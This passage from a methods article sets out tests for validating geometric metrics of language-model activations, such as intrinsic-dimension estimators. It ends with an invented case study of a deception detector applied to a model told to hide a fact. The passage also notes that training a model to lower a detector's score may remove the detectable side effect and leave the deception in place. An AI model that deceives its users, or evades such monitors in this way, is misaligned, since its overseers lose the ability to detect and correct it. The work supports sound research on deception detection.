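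The cap can produce a striking result regardless of the model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 200 prompts through a Llama model with 4,096 coordinates per layer. It found appreciable variance in only 57 to 63 directions and called the rest semantically inert. But activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95 percent of the directions would look inert in any model of that width. The measured ranks are well below 199, so the cap does not explain them entirely, but more prompts might still reveal more active directions.

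Chun and colleagues traced the bias in the participation ratio to terms in which an input is paired with itself. The sum of squared eigenvalues can also be calculated from the inner products between inputs. In the example with D = 1,000 and N = 100, the squared inner product averages 1,000 for two different inputs and about a million for an input with itself. The 100 self-pairs therefore supply 91 percent of the sum, although there are 9,900 other pairs. The correction averages only over different inputs. Brain researchers, who record only some of the neurons, have the same problem with neurons, and for P inputs and Q neurons Chun and colleagues found that roughly

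1/measured value = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value.

Every neuron in a language model is available, so the participation ratio needs correcting only for the limited number of inputs. Chun and colleagues tested this correction on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate for the last layer hardly depended on how many sentences they used. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, but it still rose toward the middle layers and fell afterwards, as the corrected one did. An uncorrected participation ratio may therefore be good enough to describe how the ratio changes across layers, but not how large it is.

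The correction removes bias, but it can turn a small error in the measured value into a large error in the corrected value. By the formula above, measured values of 90, 91 and 92 from 100 inputs correspond to true values of about 900, 1,010 and 1,150. The corrected value therefore needs an error bar.

### Compare the noise with the spacing

The most important part of calibrating a nearest-neighbour estimator is the size of the noise relative to the distance between neighbours. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 before applying it to a small network. Each sphere had 500 points in 32 coordinates, with noise of 0.05, to match the real activations. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, returning 18.7 for a circle, whose true dimension is 1.

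A rough calculation shows why, assuming a circle of radius 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every coordinate. The circumference is 6.28, so with 500 points the nearest neighbour is typically 0.006 away. Noise in both points of a pair adds 2 × 0.05² to their squared distance in each of the 32 coordinates, or 0.16 in total. That corresponds to a distance of 0.4, more than 60 times the distance to the nearest neighbour. About 64 other points lie within 0.4 of any point along the circle, and the noise determines which of them appears closest. TwoNN therefore measures the noise, which extends in 32 directions. It probably returned less than 32 because it underestimates high dimensions.

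Weaker noise leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged but makes their distances more alike. For this case, Capelli derived

estimated dimension ≈ d × (1 + 2Dσ²/r²),

where d is the true dimension, D the number of coordinates, σ the noise in each coordinate and r the distance to the nearest neighbour without noise. He tested TwoNN on points in a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, placed in 100 noisy coordinates:

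| Noise per coordinate | Estimate with 100 points | Estimate with 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.23 | 4.85 |
| 0.002 | 4.42 | 5.67 |
| 0.005 | 4.62 | 9.54 |
| 0.01 | 5.33 | 19.26 |

With 100,000 points, the nearest neighbour is about 0.07 away. Noise of 0.005, half a percent of the cube's width, adds 0.005 to the squared distance, which roughly doubles it. The formula's estimate of the dimension also roughly doubles, to almost 10. More data makes this error worse, because the neighbours move closer together while the noise stays the same.

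The number of coordinates matters as much as the noise in each. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) added noise to a ten-dimensional sphere in only 11 coordinates, and TwoNN's estimate rose from 9.40 to 9.82 and then 10.51. The middle value is close to the true dimension of 10 only because the noise raised an estimate that was too low. With 11 coordinates, the noise has just one spare direction to fill, so this calibration would be useless for activations with 4,096.

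*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats its TwoNN values as lower bounds, a common defence, because the estimator needs more points than anyone has to recover a high dimension. This is reasonable for a shortage of points but does not cover noise, which can raise the estimate above the true dimension, for example to 18.7 when the true dimension is 1.

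There are two main remedies for noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) recommends using neighbourhoods larger than the noise, which Gride does by using more distant neighbours. Chun and colleagues measure the same inputs twice and multiply the two measurements together, so that independent noise averages out. On artificial data with a known local dimension, a local version of their estimator recovered the right value where TwoNN's estimate was far too high. A language model gives identical activations when the same prompt is run again, but if wording is the unwanted variation, two paraphrases of each prompt could serve as the two measurements. Any effect of wording that both paraphrases share would remain.

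Adly decided in advance that the estimators would pass if their average error was no more than 50 percent. They failed, and Adly drew no conclusions from the network's estimated dimensions. The limit should be much tighter for comparisons, because an error of 50 percent could easily account for the difference between estimates of 18 and 22. An estimator that is accurate on simple shapes such as spheres may still fail on clusters, so calibration should include at least one shape with clusters like those in the real data.

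### Vary the sample size and the scale

The conclusion should hold at every sample size and scale that the claim covers, even if the values change. Researchers can test this by repeating the measurement with half, a quarter and a tenth of the points, and with several neighbour counts.

Dimension estimates usually change with sample size. Capelli described a molecule by the distances between ten atoms, which can vary in 24 independent directions. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 7.6 from 100 shapes, 13.1 from 10,000 and 15.6 from 200,000, without levelling off. Capelli concludes that two estimates are comparable only if they use the same number of points. Using the same number is necessary but not sufficient, as the noun and preposition samples show.

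One can also extrapolate the trend to estimate the true dimension. Capelli showed that, for smooth data, the error shrinks in powers of N^(−2/d). For the molecule, extrapolating with three versions of this formula gave estimates between 23.5 and 25.3, even though no measured value exceeded 15.6. But the extrapolation needs the right formula. For the five-dimensional cube with noise of 0.005, a formula without a noise term gave 40, whereas one with a noise term gave 5.06. The formula without a noise term also fitted the measurements very badly, which would have been the only sign of the error if the true dimension had been unknown.

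An estimate that is stable across sizes and scales can still be misleading. In high dimensions, even quadrupling the number of neighbours barely changes the distance to them, so the estimate can't vary much. Some artifacts are also stable, such as the dimension estimated from coloured noise.

### Match the samples

If the metric compares two groups of texts, the groups should have the same number of distinct final tokens, the same number of passages per token, and similar lengths, topics and genres. The difference in the metric between the groups should keep its sign and most of its size after this matching.

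Pairs of prompts that differ in one respect are often the easiest way to do this. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and applies TwoNN to the differences. Subtraction removes what the two activations share, such as their topic. It also combines the irrelevant variation in both, so the calibration should use differences too.

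When matching would discard too many inputs, weighting the inputs can help. Chun and colleagues' estimator can give each input a weight, such as one divided by the frequency of its category, so that common categories do not dominate the estimate. Weighting cannot make up for a category missing from the sample.

Matching controls only for the variables someone chose to match. It can also remove part of a real effect. If a model needs more words to deceive than to tell the truth, comparing only answers of equal length leaves out some typical deceptive answers. It is therefore best to report the result both before and after matching.

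### Compare with null models

A null model should preserve one rival explanation and remove the claimed structure. If the value measured on real data lies well outside the null model's range, the rival explanation alone is not enough to explain it.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data of equal covariance | The average and the variance in every direction | Clusters, curvature and other finer structure |
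| Shuffled labels | All the activations | The link between activations and labels |
| Shuffled words in the input | The vocabulary and the length | Word order and most of the meaning |
| Untrained network | The inputs and the architecture | Everything learned in training |

Gaussian surrogates are the closest counterpart to phase-randomized surrogates for separate prompts. With few inputs, they need some care:

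1. Subtract the average activation and find the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies, with the variance along each.
2. Keep the directions and their variances.
3. Replace the positions of the inputs along each direction with random Gaussian numbers. Adjust these so that they average zero, have the original variance, and are uncorrelated between directions.
4. Run the estimator on the result with the original settings, and repeat with new random numbers, for example 39 times.

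The adjustment in step 3 is easy to forget. Suppose 100 inputs give a participation ratio of 91. Without the adjustment, surrogates drawn from a Gaussian with the measured covariance would have a participation ratio of only about 47, because sampling 100 points lowers it a second time. The gap would look like structure in the network.

Standard methods exist for making surrogate data from the tokens of a single text. The textbook *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) lists three: shuffling the values, randomizing the phases, and randomizing the phases while adjusting the amplitudes. Activations have many coordinates, so every coordinate should get the same random phase shift at each frequency. This preserves correlations between coordinates as well as over time.

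An untrained network is a demanding comparison because it can still preserve similarities between the inputs. But its activations may have a very different scale or spread of variance from the trained network's, and that alone could explain a difference in the metric.

Another useful control is to apply the whole method behind a deception metric to an irrelevant distinction, such as formal and informal answers. If it separates those answers as well as it separates deceptive from honest ones, it responds to differences in general rather than to deception specifically. Adly's experiment suggests this control. To test whether a network benefits from having a task's symmetry built in, Adly also built in a wrong symmetry of the same size. The network with the wrong symmetry did worse than one with no symmetry, so the benefit could not come from just any constraint.

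### Check against theorems

Mathematics alone can rule out some interpretations. For example, a theorem by Schulte and Rügamer rules out the claim that a layer adds dimensions, in the limit of small distances. They add that the dimension cannot fall either if there is also a bound on how much the layer squeezes distances together. A change in the estimated dimension across such a layer must come from the scale or the sample.

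An interpretation passes if it contradicts no theorem whose conditions hold. It is easy to apply a theorem where its conditions fail, as happened when the theorem about layers was applied to a finite scale or a single token position. A theorem can also be true but irrelevant to the result, like an upper bound far above every measured value.

### Correct for choices among layers and settings

Researchers often try every layer and several neighbour counts, then report the best result. Suppose a metric contains no information about deception, and a team tests it on 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers. With 40 layers and six neighbour counts, there are 240 results. If they were independent, the best AUC would average about 0.66, even though the expected AUC for each is 0.5.

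The remedy is a permutation null that repeats the whole search after each shuffle of the labels. Gröger and colleagues note that statisticians have used such methods since the 1990s, but that no one had applied them to searches for similar layers. They also show that the inflation grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raises the limit on the inflation by only about 40 percent. Even a modest search is risky if the sample is small, though a large sample makes the search fairly harmless.

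The correction covers only the choices that someone recorded. Adly disclosed that the main measure of the symmetry experiment was chosen after a first look at the data, and called the study exploratory for that reason. A shuffling test can correct for such a choice only if the choice is repeated on the shuffled data. Choosing the layer and settings on one set of data and reporting the result on another avoids the problem.

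### Beat simple baselines

A detector should be compared with the length of the answer, the length of the activation vector, the distance to the average honest answer, a linear probe, and a classifier that reads only the text. It passes if it does better than all of them, or if adding it to the best of them improves detection on new data.

Cho and colleagues give a good reason to start with the simplest geometry. Across eleven models from five families, they conclude that detecting correct answers requires only the averages of two groups, and that correctness occupies only two to eight dimensions. A more elaborate measure may therefore be indirectly detecting the difference between those averages.

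Baselines can be unfairly weak. A linear probe trained on 50 examples may perform worse than a geometric metric that needs no labels, but easily outperform it when trained on 500. A metric that performs worse than a probe may still be useful where labels are unavailable, provided that nobody used labels to choose its layer or threshold.

### Predict on new models and data

The layer, preprocessing, reference set and threshold should be fixed before the test, which should use a model and inputs that played no part in choosing them. The pass condition should be a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because a metric with a good AUC can still be useless at the chosen threshold. If the metric needs recalibration for each new model, the test should include that step, and the results should state how many labels it required.

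Adly's study shows why a single result isn't enough to judge how uncertain an estimate is. The experiment measured how quickly the saving in training data grows with the size of the built-in symmetry. The first estimate was 1.28, close to the 1 that theory predicts. A replication with a finer range of sample sizes gave −0.82 and was inconclusive, and a third version gave 0.47.

Success on new data shows that a signal is common to the settings tested, but not that it will appear in untested ones. Real examples of deception are also hard to find, and a model that plays a liar on request may have different activations from one that conceals something for its own reasons.

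### Intervene on the structure and observe behaviour

If a structure is part of how a model deceives, changing it should change the deception. This can be tested by moving or removing the structure during generation and comparing the effect on behaviour with that of a random change of the same size. The behaviour should change in the predicted direction, by more than it does with the random change, and the text should stay coherent. Cho and colleagues used both steering, which adds a direction to the activations, and erasure, which removes it.

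A successful intervention does not identify a unique structure. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* describes directions that have no measurable effect on the output. Adding any of them to a working steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the model uses. The number of such directions is less certain, because the paper's estimate relies on directions along which the activations from 200 prompts hardly vary. Pushing activations along a direction that ordinary prompts never use might still affect the output.

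A detector can be useful without passing this test, because structure that is only a side effect of deception can still indicate deception. But if developers train a model to lower the detector's score, they may remove the side effect and leave the deception.

### Which tests each use requires

No single source sets out all ten tests. Some of the standards come from published work, while others are a synthesis of the cases. The grading below, which depends on how the metric is used, is also a synthesis. Exploration means looking for ideas worth testing, a published claim presents a result as true, and a deployment decision is a decision to release or monitor a model based on the result.

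| Test | Exploration | Published claim | Deployment decision | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand and scale | Required | Required | Required, with the link to the risk | Synthesis |
| Calibration | One known shape | Several shapes, with an error limit set in advance | The same, under the conditions of use | Adly; Chun and colleagues; the tighter limit for comparisons is a synthesis |
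| Sample size and scale | Two sample sizes | Full curves | Every sample size used in practice | Capelli; Facco and colleagues |
| Sample composition | List the differences | Matched samples | Matched samples and separate error rates for each group of users | Osman and colleagues; the error rates are a synthesis |
| Null models | Shuffled labels | One for each rival explanation | The same | Theiler; Ansuini and colleagues; the adjusted surrogates and the irrelevant distinction are a synthesis |
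| Theorems | Optional | Required | Required | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Choices of layer and setting | Record all of them | Correct for the search | Fix them in advance | Gröger and colleagues |
| Simple baselines | Optional | Report them all | Must improve on them | Synthesis |
| New models and data | Optional | At least one of each | The model and inputs in actual use | Synthesis |
| Intervention | Optional | Required for claims about causes | Required if training might affect the score | Synthesis, with methods from Cho and colleagues |

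Researchers exploring a new metric need to run only a few of the tests, because a false lead does little harm as long as they call it a lead. Requiring all ten would discourage people from trying new metrics. When a metric informs a deployment decision, it should pass almost all of them, because errors in that decision affect people who never saw the analysis.

### An invented deception metric

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team instructs a model to hide a fact in some conversations and not in others, and collects 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers. For each answer, the team takes the activation at the last token in layer 20 and estimates the local dimension from its 20 nearest neighbours among 2,000 other honest answers. The estimate averages 22 for deceptive answers and 17 for honest ones, and it separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. The team reports that deception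 uses five extra dimensions.

The first test changes how the metric should be described. It measures how similar the distances are from an answer to its 20 nearest honest answers, and does not directly measure how many variables the model uses to deceive.

In calibration, artificial clouds with true dimensions of 17 and 22 give estimates of 12 and 15, which are in the right order but too low. In a test closer to its own set-up, the team then moves a point straight off a cloud with an estimated dimension of 17. By the same reasoning as in Capelli's noise formula, a shift of 0.54 times the distance to the neighbours multiplies the estimate by 1 + 0.54², or 1.29, which gives 22. Deceptive answers could therefore lie slightly outside the honest cloud without any extra dimensions. The team has to drop the claim about five dimensions, but the metric might still detect deception.

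The gap between the groups stays between 4 and 6 with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 reference answers, and with 10, 20 or 40 neighbours. The metric passes this test, though over a narrow range of distances.

The deceptive answers average 90 tokens and the honest ones 40, and the two groups often concern different subjects. Matching the answers to remove these differences lowers the AUC more, to 0.74 on 400 pairs with the same question and similar length.

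| What the team tests on the 400 pairs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Local dimension | 0.74 |
| Local dimension on Gaussian data with each group's average and covariance | 0.73 |
| Local dimension in an untrained network | 0.56 |
| Distance to the average honest answer | 0.75 |
| Nearest of two averages | 0.80 |
| Classifier that reads only the text | 0.81 |

The Gaussian data do almost as well as the real activations, so the signal comes from the position and overall spread of the two groups and does not depend on curvature or other fine structure. The untrained network does much worse, which suggests that most of the signal depends on training. No theorem rules out the reworded claim. The original wording suggested that layer 20 creates new dimensions for deception, which would have required an argument about scale and token position.

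A team tries 40 layers and six settings and gets a best AUC of 0.74. It then shuffles the labels and repeats the search many times. The best AUC exceeds 0.57 in only 5 percent of these repetitions, so the search alone does not explain the 0.74.

However, three of the baselines do better than local dimension, and adding local dimension to the text classifier does not change the classifier's AUC of 0.81. On a second model, with the same layer and threshold, local dimension has an AUC of 0.58. The threshold flags 9 percent of honest answers in the second model, compared with 1 percent in the first.

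In the last test, the team moves the activations of deceptive answers toward those of honest answers during generation until the estimated dimension falls to 17. This does not make the model more honest. It still hides the fact in 70 percent of conversations, compared with 72 percent without the change and 71 percent with a random change of the same size.

The metric was worth exploring because it led the team to discover that the activations for honest and deceptive answers differ in position. A paper could claim that, in one model, instructed deception shifts the final activation away from those of honest answers, and that two averages detect this shift better than local dimension does. The results don't support the claim that deception has a higher dimension. For deployment, the team should drop the metric and test the text classifier and the two averages on uninstructed deception.
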